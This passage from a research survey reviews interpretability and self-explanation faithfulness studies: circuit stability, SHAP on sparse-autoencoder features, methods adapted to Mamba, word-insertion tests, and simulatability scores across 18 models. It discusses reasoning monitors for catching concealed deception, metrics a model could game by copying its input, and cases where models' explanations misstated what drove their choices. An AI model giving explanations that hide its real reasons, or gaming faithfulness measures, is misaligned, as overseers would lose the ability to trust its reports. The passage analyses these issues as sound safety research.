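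Llama's circuits varied more than GPT-2's, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that these methods do not scale easily. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) points instead to the design of the attention heads. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share some of their computation, circuits concentrated in one or two heads and stayed stable between easy and hard inputs. In models with separate heads, as in GPT-2, circuits spread over tens to hundreds of heads and changed between easy and hard inputs. Llama-3.2 uses the grouped design, so the two studies seem to conflict. Both findings could hold if a circuit keeps the same main heads while its weaker connections change from sample to sample.

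### SHAP on sparse-autoencoder features

Attribution methods can also score a network's internal features instead of its input words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tried this on one layer of GPT-2 Small, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 features and sentences from film reviews. They trained small classifiers to predict sentiment from the SAE features and ran SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input on those classifiers. To measure each feature's real effect, they changed it and recorded how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

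On a classifier with one hidden layer, the three attribution methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the size of the real effects were only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

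The low correlations may not be due to a flaw in SHAP, however. SHAP explained the classifier, while the intervention tested GPT-2. Even a perfect explanation of the classifier would correlate poorly with the intervention results if GPT-2 used the features differently from the classifier.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a sentiment clause, SHAP scored 0.79 at separating the affected features from the others, where guessing would score 0.5. When they deleted a sentiment word, SHAP scored 0.52. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out.

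### Recurrent and state-space models

Researchers developed nearly all these methods on transformers, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that many do not directly apply to other designs. The main alternatives are modern recurrent networks such as RWKV and state-space models such as Mamba. Both compress the text so far into a state of fixed size. In Mamba, the state $h_t$ and output $y_t$ at token $x_t$ are

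$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t \qquad\qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ themselves depend on the input, so the network can keep or discard information selectively.

Methods that need only a residual stream can be applied unchanged to recurrent networks such as Mamba, which also have one. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. They fine-tuned both models to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob". They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from the activations, on easy prompts without "Bob". On hard prompts with "Bob", the probes scored 0.71 on Mamba and 0.67 on BTLM, where guessing gives 0.5. Steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change behaviour, also worked on both models but had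 a slightly smaller effect on Mamba. The tuned lens, which predicts the next token from a middle layer's activations, gave better predictions at later layers of Mamba, as it does in transformers. Paulo and colleagues did not test circuits.

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs new rules for Mamba. The method should pass on exactly as much relevance as it receives at each layer, and Mamba breaks this in three places. One is a gate that multiplies two quantities computed from the same input. In the simplest case, $y = x \cdot x$ with $x = 3$, the output is 9, but gradient times input gives 6 × 3 = 18. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari et al., 2024) corrects this by treating half of the product as a constant, which brings the result back to 9. For the other two places, it treats $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants and makes a similar change to Mamba's activation function.

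Their faithfulness score is the difference between the results of removing the least relevant words first and removing the most relevant words first. On SST-2 with the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, the new rules score 1.16, ordinary relevance propagation 0.82, integrated gradients 0.32 and gradient times input −0.04. In a separate test on SST-2, dropping the rule for $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ cut the score from 1.98 to 0.58, while dropping either of the other two rules lowered it by at most 0.26. A gradient method that runs on Mamba unchanged may therefore still explain it badly.

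Circuit analysis of Mamba requires a new choice of components. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) adapted the name task to Mamba. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, later tested whether the units that respond most strongly to the start of a text or a new line are the ones that matter. Mamba updates its state especially strongly at these points. In the original Mamba, switching off the responsive channels did far more damage than switching off random ones. Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, and switching off a different set of heads, which shared only 13 of 254 with the responsive set, had at least as large an effect as switching off the responsive set. This resembles the Llama circuits that shared three connections, though four Pythia transformers that Jiang and Zhang tested did not show a comparable pattern.

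It is not yet clear whether Mamba and transformers learn the same features. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a small Mamba and matched each feature to the most similar one in a small Pythia model, by how often the two were active on the same tokens. They report that 99.98 per cent of the features align. But they chose the threshold for alignment, a Jaccard index of 0.35, after seeing that the values ran from 0.23 to 0.41, and they used no random baseline. Two unrelated features that are each active on 55 per cent of tokens would have an index of 0.38 by chance, which is above the threshold. SAE features should be active on far fewer tokens than that, but without a baseline the result is weak evidence that the two models learn the same features.

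*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that only 5 per cent of features are transferable between Mamba and a transformer. Similarity was 0.78 when measured by activations and 0.23 by function. Features that activate on the same words can evidently have different functions in the two networks, so matching activations alone cannot show that an explanation applies to both.

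## Self-explanations from 75 models, tested by inserted words

Self-explanations have become a common basis for comparing commercial models with open ones of very different sizes, because they require only text, not the model weights that all the methods for internal components need. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, one of the broadest comparisons, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted single words into the inputs of 75 models and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the words that had changed their answers.

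Some self-explanations are easy to check with text alone because they have a fixed form. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, give the example of a model that rejects a job applicant. They ask it to change a few words of the CV so that it would accept, and it replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The edit counts as faithful if the model accepts the new CV in a separate conversation. They also asked models to list or black out the words they needed, then checked whether the models could still answer without those words. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, edits worked consistently only on film reviews, while word lists worked only on two of the other three tasks.

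Explanations in ordinary prose are harder to check. They may rely on background knowledge that isn't in the input, so there may be no words to remove.

### Describing the cause or being the cause

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties that researchers had often both called faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it describes what drove the answer. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depended on the written reasoning, which is possible only if the model writes the reasoning before it answers.

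Researchers typically test whether a model's answer causally depends on its reasoning by editing the reasoning. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy describe an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues changed a step such as "2 + 3 = 5" to "2 + 3 = 6" and checked whether the final answer changed to match. Madsen and colleagues doubt that the test is completely valid, because a model may treat the false step as a typo and ignore it.

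If a model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer, but it may still accurately describe what caused it. An answer can also depend on an explanation from which a reader learns nothing true, for example if the model uses words in an unusual sense or encodes information in its phrasing. Siegel and colleagues also expect more capable models to solve more tasks without writing out any reasoning, which would leave less causal dependence to measure. Both of their papers test explanatory faithfulness.

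### The counterfactual test

Nobody knows the real reasons for a model's answer, but a researcher can add a new one by changing the input. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a counterfactual test based on this idea. The researcher inserts a word into the input and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the word influenced it, and the new explanation should mention the word.

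Siegel and colleagues illustrate a pass and a failure with Qwen2.5-72B, an instruction-following model with 72 billion parameters. The task is to decide whether a text entails a claim, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A teacher in a museum tells her students to be quiet | An older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building |
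| Claim | The teacher wants her class to enjoy a field trip | An older man is outdoors |
| Inserted word | "exultantly", before "enjoy" | "greyish", before "building" |
| Answer before | Neutral, 100% | Neutral, 99.8% |
| Answer after | Contradiction, 97.2% | Entailment, 93.8% |
| New explanation | Being quiet contradicts enjoying the trip exultantly | Sweeping the ground implies being outdoors |
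| Mentions the word? | Yes | No |

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues call the second explanation unfaithful because it doesn't indicate that "greyish" had such a large effect. They acknowledge that this verdict depends on an assumption. An inserted word may shift a model's focus to other parts of the input, and the answer may then depend on those parts. If "greyish" made Qwen give more weight to the sweeping, its explanation was accurate about the sweeping but left out why the sweeping mattered more. They think an explanation should mention the word even then, since the answer changed when the word appeared. This standard is demanding because Qwen explains the altered text in a fresh context, with no record of its earlier answer, so it would have to work out what it would have said without the word.

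The 2023 study tested versions of T5-base fine-tuned on human-written explanations. When an insertion changed the answer, the explanation left out the inserted text in 41 to 60 per cent of cases on the entailment task and in 67 to 88 per cent on two common-sense tasks. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues warn against reading their results as overall rates of unfaithfulness. A search that tries more insertions will find more failures, and passing the test does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

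### Why repeating the input gets full marks

The score on the counterfactual test, or hit rate, is the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect hit rate by copying its entire input as the explanation. The inserted word is then always present, but the reader learns nothing about which words mattered.

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real explanations. They gave Llama 2 models 20 examples with human explanations to imitate. One dataset, ECQA, has common-sense questions with five options, and its human explanations are long because they also argue against the wrong options. Another, ComVE, asks which of two sentences violates common sense. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model when it answered before explaining:

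| Dataset | Influential insertions left out of the explanation | Correlation between influence and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (entailment) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations leave out the fewest influential words, so they look the most faithful on the original test. But they repeat so much of the question that they mention uninfluential words almost as often as influential ones, and their correlation is the lowest of the three.

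The last column is the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which the 2024 paper introduced. It correlates whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 or 0) with how far the word shifted the model's probabilities. The size of the shift is the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the insertion. For "exultantly", "neutral" fell from 1.000 to 0.028 and "contradiction" rose from 0 to 0.972, so the distance is (0.972 + 0.972) / 2 = 0.97. The original test counts only changes in the top answer. It would class an insertion that raises one answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent as influential and one that raises it from 1 to 49 per cent as uninfluential, although the second shift is much larger.

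The CCT needs output probabilities, which many companies do not provide. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler version, phi-CCT, in which influence is also 1 or 0, depending on whether the top answer changed. This version does not distinguish small shifts from large ones, but intermediate shifts were rare. Across their experiments, phi-CCT accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the CCT, while the original test accounted for only 9 per cent.

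They also defined what it means to game such a measure. A measure is $\alpha$-gameable if a model can score $\alpha$ when its mentions are statistically independent of influence. The original test is 1-gameable on any dataset, since a model that answers at random and copies out its input gets a score of 1. For both correlational tests, $\alpha$ is at most 0, because two independent quantities have zero correlation. (If a model mentions every inserted word, the correlation is strictly undefined, since the mentions never vary.)

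### How rare influence favours brief explanations

Most random insertions do not change a model's answer. On ComVE, only 1.4 per cent of them changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B. This imbalance has a large effect on phi-CCT. Let $h$ be the hit rate, $u$ the share of uninfluential insertions that the explanations mention (the false-alarm rate), and $k$ the number of influential insertions divided by the number of uninfluential ones. Then:

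$$\text{phi-CCT}=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h-u)}{\sqrt{(hk+u)\big((1-h)k+(1-u)\big)}}$$

Suppose a wordy model mentions 60 per cent of influential insertions and 10 per cent of uninfluential ones. A terse model mentions 30 per cent and 1 per cent. Their scores are:

| | Wordy model | Terse model |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of insertion equally common ($k=1$) | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Influential insertions a hundred times rarer ($k=0.01$) | 0.16 | 0.25 |

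The order of the two models reverses between the two rows, even though neither model's behaviour changes. With 100 influential and 10,000 uninfluential insertions, the wordy model makes 60 correct mentions and 1,000 false alarms, so about 6 per cent of its mentions are correct. The terse model makes 30 correct mentions and 100 false alarms, so 23 per cent of its mentions are correct.

A reader who wants to trust every word an explanation singles out might reasonably prefer the terse model. But the inserted words are rarely influential here, mainly because the researchers choose them at random. If they chose words more likely to matter, the wordy model would score higher. A difference in phi-CCT between two models may therefore reflect how much each tends to write.

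The same distortion appeared within a single model, Qwen2.5-72B, which scored higher on both correlational tests when Siegel and colleagues asked for concise explanations rather than comprehensive ones. The distortion also affected their comparison of pretrained models, which imitated human explanations, with instruction-tuned models, which have further training in following requests. On phi-CCT, the instruction-tuned models scored higher on ECQA and the pretrained models on e-SNLI. Human explanations are longer than the instruction-tuned models' explanations on ECQA and shorter on e-SNLI, so the shorter explanations scored higher on both datasets.

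### A score for several lengths at once

To avoid this problem, Siegel and colleagues proposed F-AUROC, the area under a curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate. Each model explains its answers under five length settings ("very concise", "concise", "comprehensive", "very comprehensive" and no length instruction), and each setting gives one point on the plot. Two more points represent never mentioning the inserted word (0, 0) and always mentioning it (1, 1). The curve joins the outermost points with straight lines, which is valid because a user could reach any point on a line by choosing randomly between the two prompts at its ends.

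A useless set of explanations has an F-AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect set has an F-AUROC of 1. If the wordy and terse results above came from one model under two instructions, its F-AUROC would be 0.76, however rare the influential insertions were. The score takes both styles into account, so the model's default length affects it much less.

F-AUROC can still score a model too high when there is little data. Points above the diagonal increase the area, but points below it do not reduce it, so random error can only push the score of a model no better than chance above 0.5. This error should be small for most models in the study, but it may be larger for the smallest ones, which often failed to write answers in the required format and so left fewer cases to measure.

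### The 75 models

The models come from 13 families. They are 34 open pretrained models, the instruction-tuned version of each, and seven commercial models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and five versions of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0). The paper gives their range as 500 million to 72 billion parameters, although its list also includes a pair with 110 billion. The newest date from early 2025.

Siegel and colleagues tested them on e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, with 20,000 insertions for each dataset, or about two per text on e-SNLI and 20 per pair of sentences on ComVE. They inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, had Qwen2.5-72B judge whether each altered sentence still made sense, and kept the best 5 per cent. Besides the length instructions, they varied whether the model explained before or after answering and, for instruction-tuned models, whether the prompt contained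 human explanations. Running the open models took about 80,000 hours of data-centre GPU time.

Within each family, larger instruction-tuned models had a higher F-AUROC. In the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), larger models achieved better combinations of hit rate and false-alarm rate, so the improvement did not come just from changing the length of explanations. Instruction tuning let users control length but did not clearly improve the available combinations of the two rates. Explaining before answering did not improve faithfulness, perhaps because these tasks need little reasoning.

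All the faithfulness measures also rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC had the strongest association. Siegel and colleagues suggest this is because F-AUROC is less noisy. That explanation works only if accurate models really are more faithful. The association would also be strong if F-AUROC partly measured general competence.

### Why larger models might score higher

A second test showed a similar trend with model size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models to make small edits to film reviews and e-SNLI texts that would reverse the models' answers. An edit counted as faithful if the same model then changed its answer. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

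Neither result shows that larger models have more information about their own processing. A large model may just be better at turning a favourable review into a hostile one, which any competent classifier would call negative. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy had noted this possibility. If a model imitates people well enough when classifying and editing text, its edits will pass the check even if it cannot predict its own behaviour.

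Siegel and colleagues raise the same concern about inserted words. An everyday task may have one natural way to reach the answer. A model that solves the task that way and has learned to write plausible explanations will describe its reasons correctly without any insight into them. They suggest testing this on ambiguous tasks with several plausible routes to an answer, using insertions that affect only some of the routes.

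Hit rates may also be hard to compare because each model is influenced by different words. A small model may change its answer because of almost any odd word, such as "greyish", which no sensible explanation would mention. If a larger model changes its answer mainly for words that alter the meaning, such as "exultantly", an ordinary explanation will usually mention them. The larger model would then have a higher hit rate even if it were no better at detecting what influenced its answers. Comparing two models only on words that changed both their answers would help to show whether the gap comes from better detection or from different words.

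### What inserted words can miss

The test inserts only single adjectives and adverbs, so the results don't show whether self-explanations reflect the influence of a name, a number or a whole sentence. The test also penalises explanations for mentioning redundant evidence. If a text already supports a confident answer, inserting a second, equally good piece of evidence hardly changes the probabilities, so the test counts it as uninfluential. Occlusion underrates "entertainment" and "education" in the film review for the same reason.

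Siegel and colleagues detect mentions by matching the inserted word or another form with the same stem, which misses synonyms. In the 2023 study, a manual check of 800 cases found no paraphrases, but those models had learned from short human explanations, and modern chat models may rephrase more. Matching also counts words that an explanation repeats only in passing. When "badly" was inserted into the claim "a dog eats his food", the probabilities shifted by only 0.02, but Llama 2's explanation counted as a mention because it said that a dog eating badly has nothing to do with a child holding a dress. *NeuroFaith* (2025), which compares explanations with a model's internal representations, criticises the test for accepting an explanation just because the inserted word appears in it. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that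 this would introduce other errors.

Inserting a word can also spoil a ComVE question. One pair contrasts "Rocks may float when placed in water" with "Rocks sink when placed in water". After the second sentence was changed to "Rocks mutely sink when placed in water", Qwen2.5-72B chose it as the one that violates common sense. Both sentences are now odd, so there may be no right answer. The test is still usable because it concerns only why the model answered as it did.

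Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, because the tests never examine the model's internal workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that if inserting a word changes the output, the model's reasoning does depend on that word in that context. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a sound test, since an earlier method for finding a model's knowledge in its activations often picked up unrelated features. Neither argument establishes how often the insertion test is correct, which would require explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful.

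The choice of tasks probably matters most for safety. Developers hope to monitor models by reading their reasoning, especially to catch reasons that people would disapprove of, such as prejudice or deception. A model has little reason to hide that "exultantly" changed its answer to a question about a field trip. Siegel and colleagues warn that results on everyday tasks could therefore overestimate faithfulness in the cases that matter for safety. They propose tasks where the best accuracy requires using information the model has been told to ignore.

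*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which Siegel co-wrote, argues that tests of this kind do not scale to frontier models because such models resist attempts to bias their answers. Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer after 1.4 per cent of ComVE insertions, or about 280 of 20,000. A model that changed its answer a tenth as often would leave only about 28 cases from which to estimate its hit rate.

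### Training a model on the score

A measure that is hard to game could also serve as a training target. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an influential insertion or left out an uninfluential one, and 0 otherwise. If only 1.4 per cent of insertions were influential, a model could get 98.6 per cent of the maximum reward by never mentioning an insertion. Cheah and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of both kinds, which reduced the reward for this strategy to 50 per cent.

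With random words, phi-CCT on new texts from the same datasets rose to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. These figures are not comparable with scores from the 75 models, because balanced data alone can raise phi-CCT from 0.16 to 0.52, as it did for the wordy model. The labels for influence came from each model before training, and Cheah and colleagues did not check how much its answers changed afterwards. Some of the gain may also have come from the trained model's answers moving towards the old labels.

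The models' explanations became shorter, especially when they did not mention the inserted word, and the models did not learn to copy more of the prompt. Cheah and colleagues interpret the shortening as caution, since a shorter explanation is less likely to mention an uninfluential word by accident. A shorter explanation may also leave out context that a human overseer needs. The skill transferred only weakly to a different kind of insertion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Llama, trained only on random words, scored 0.178 on these hints, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer.

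## Self-explanations from 18 models, tested by predicting behaviour

Inserting words into a model's input tests whether an explanation mentions one particular influence. Simulatability is a broader measure of how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. Early studies used people as observers, but most recent ones use language models.

### Human observers

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) recruited 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of small neural classifiers on film reviews and census records. In forward simulation, the students studied explained examples and then predicted the output for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input, its output and an explanation, and predicted the output for an edited version of that input. They made every prediction twice, before and after seeing the explanations. Half the classifiers'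 outputs in the test were wrong, so the students could not do well just by giving the correct label.

In one item, the classifier had labelled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny moment". LIME had given "funny" and "moment" positive scores, which suggested that the label would stay the same, and it did. With LIME or a method that points to a similar known example, five of six predictions were right, compared with three of six before.

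Only two of 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on census records, and the similar-example method raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. On film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by only 1.0 point. No group repeated the predictions without explanations, so practice may also have contributed to the gains. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

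*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an observer could use prose explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict the models' answers to related questions. In one example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. A reader would expect it to say the same of pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The paper measured precision, the share of related questions on which the observer's inference matches the model's answer. On yes-or-no factual questions, precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4. It had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01, compared with 0.39 between different people's plausibility ratings).

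Precision has no baseline, however. An observer who knows where pork is sold might predict many of GPT-4's answers without reading its explanation.

### Normalised simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* adds the missing baseline. The explained model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a related case, and predicts the explained model's answer to that case. It then predicts again with the explanation. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

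$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.82, NSG is 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28, so they removed 28 per cent of the predictor's errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no change in accuracy, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

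Like the normalisation of removal scores, NSG places a result between two limits, but its upper limit is perfect prediction, which is impossible for some models. If a model gives different answers to the same question on different runs, no explanation can make it fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and estimated the highest attainable NSG as 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The two models' measured scores were nearly equal, at 35.6 and 34.9 per cent, but Qwen reached 46 per cent of its attainable maximum and Gemma 38 per cent.

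### Related cases from real records

Six of the seven datasets are tables of records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. A template turns each record into a short description, and the model being explained makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether an employee will leave soon. The related case is another record from the same table that differs in at most two features. The seventh contains traffic dilemmas, which a program generates in pairs.

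Artificial edits can describe impossible cases, a problem that records avoid. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier editing method on the breast cancer data, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at or after 40. Records can also differ in two features at once, so they can show whether an explanation captures how features combine. The staff turnover table is synthetic, though, so not every record describes a real person.

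Mayne and colleagues use "vanishing signal" for the loss of evidence when stronger models stop following misleading hints or making visible reasoning errors. A good model should still change its answer when a patient's age or symptoms change in a way that matters, so related cases should keep providing evidence.

### Results for the 18 models

The explained models come from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five predictors worked on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each dataset. The experiments date from January 2026, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The table shows ten of the 18, with all figures in per cent:

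| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
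| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Explanations helped predict the behaviour of all 18 models, with NSG ranging from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, scored highest.

The last column shows how many explanations Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, about 5 to 15 per cent of the total. An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it, even if they would have been wrong without it. The name is too strong for some of these explanations, because some cases are hard for every predictor and some answers may have been unusual for the explained model.

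NSG also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8 per cent on the diabetes records but 6.0 per cent on the traffic dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma model made predictions worse. Scores were also low in a smaller test on questions about social stereotypes, at 9.4 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 2.9 per cent for Gemma 3 27B.

Across the income dataset, all five predictors failed about equally often whether or not race or sex differed between the two records, but more often when education or occupation differed. The explanations there seem to fail more because it is hard to explain how relevant features count than because models conceal prejudice. In one case that might suggest concealment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married executive earned over $50,000 and called her occupation the dominant factor, without mentioning race or marital status. It then predicted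 the opposite for a Black, divorced executive who was otherwise the same. Since both race and marital status differed, we cannot tell from this pair which of them mattered.

### A traffic dilemma

In one dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier. It explained that the number of deaths was the same either way and that staying on the current path is generally better than swerving into people.

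The related case swaps the men and the women. The explanation implies that GPT-5.2 should continue ahead again, but the model swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 also justified its first choice by a principle against active harm, then swerved in the second case. Both models spared the women each time, so the victims' gender may have mattered more than the stated principle.

However, each model answered each version only once. If GPT-5.2 were almost indifferent between the options, its answer might change from run to run by chance. In another dilemma, with five deaths on each side, it wrote that it had chosen "arbitrarily" because the question required an answer. That explanation could be accurate, but it would not help a predictor and so would not raise the model's NSG. Running both versions many times would distinguish an arbitrary choice from a consistent preference for sparing women.

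### Explanations written by other models

A gain in accuracy does not show that a model knows its own reasons. Any sensible discussion of a patient's symptoms might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family and excluded predictors from the families involved. These are the results:

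| Family of the explained model | NSG, own explanation (%) | NSG, another model's explanation (%) | Second score as a share of the first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 88 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 92 |

Self-explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and each difference was statistically significant. But about nine-tenths of the gain remained when a different model wrote the explanation.

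An example shows where the rest comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low salary and junior post given her age and education. In the related case, the employee had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when they saw each model's own explanation, and both wrong when they saw the other model's explanation instead.

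Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model's decisions that an outside observer cannot obtain. The experiment shows that explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them, but it does not show that an outside observer could not obtain that information. Sonnet was explaining its own prediction that the employee would leave and had not been asked to explain GPT-5.2's. Even a perfectly accurate account of Sonnet's reasons would be a poor basis for predicting GPT-5.2's answers, because the two models weigh the facts differently. A stronger test would give an outside model many of GPT-5.2's past answers and ask it to explain the new one.

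The advantage could also come from habit. If GPT-5.2 tends both to write about length of service and to base its answers on it, its explanations will predict its answers even if it doesn't inspect its own processing. Such explanations would still be useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

Access to hidden reasoning is a less likely cause of the advantage, though a model could copy its explanation from its own reasoning, which other models never saw. The Gemma 3 models, which do not produce such reasoning, also had an advantage, and GPT-5.2 had an advantage of 8.9 points with its reasoning switched off.

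### How far to trust a model as the observer

Using language models in place of human observers makes large experiments affordable, but their predictions may differ from people's. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human observers, using a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (0.49 and 0.50). On judgments of which of two replies people prefer, the figures were 0.30 and 0.27, so people agreed too little with one another to be a reliable standard.

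The strength of the predictor matters too. The table gives results across the explained models. A false change is a prediction that the explained model will change its answer when the model keeps it. The NSG column is calculated from the two accuracies.

| Predictor | Accuracy without / with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | False changes without / with explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 / 76.9 | 34 | 38.8 / 20.4 |
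| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 / 77.8 | 33 | 35.4 / 18.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 / 79.5 | 36 | 29.9 / 14.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 / 83.2 | 24 | 21.0 / 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 / 84.2 | 23 | 17.2 / 11.8 |

The two strongest predictors gained least from the explanations, even after normalisation, though the comparison is inexact because they handled fewer pairs. They could already infer much of what the explanations contained. The signal in this test may therefore also shrink as predictors improve, even if the explained models stay the same. The predictors broadly agreed on which models gave the most helpful explanations, so the choice of predictor affects the size of the gain more than the ranking.

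A more serious concern is that the explanations may have helped only by making the predictors expect fewer changes. Without an explanation, they expected too many. For gpt-oss-20b, false changes fell by 17.2 points with explanations, while overall accuracy rose by 10.9. If the explained models kept their answers in about 63 per cent of pairs, the fall in false changes would account for the whole improvement (0.63 × 17.2 ≈ 10.9), and the explanations would not have improved gpt-oss-20b's ability to predict real changes. A rule that always predicts the original answer would be a useful extra baseline. On a model that kept its answer 80 per cent of the time, the rule would score 80 per cent, about as well as the predictors did with explanations.

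*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often predict a classifier's output by doing the task themselves. Half of the classifier's outputs in the test were wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Yet on several datasets a language model scored above 0.7 when it knew only the task and the names of the classes, so it must have predicted at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed its predictions very little.

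To prevent this, researchers can replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. An explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for beat every real explanation method they tested.

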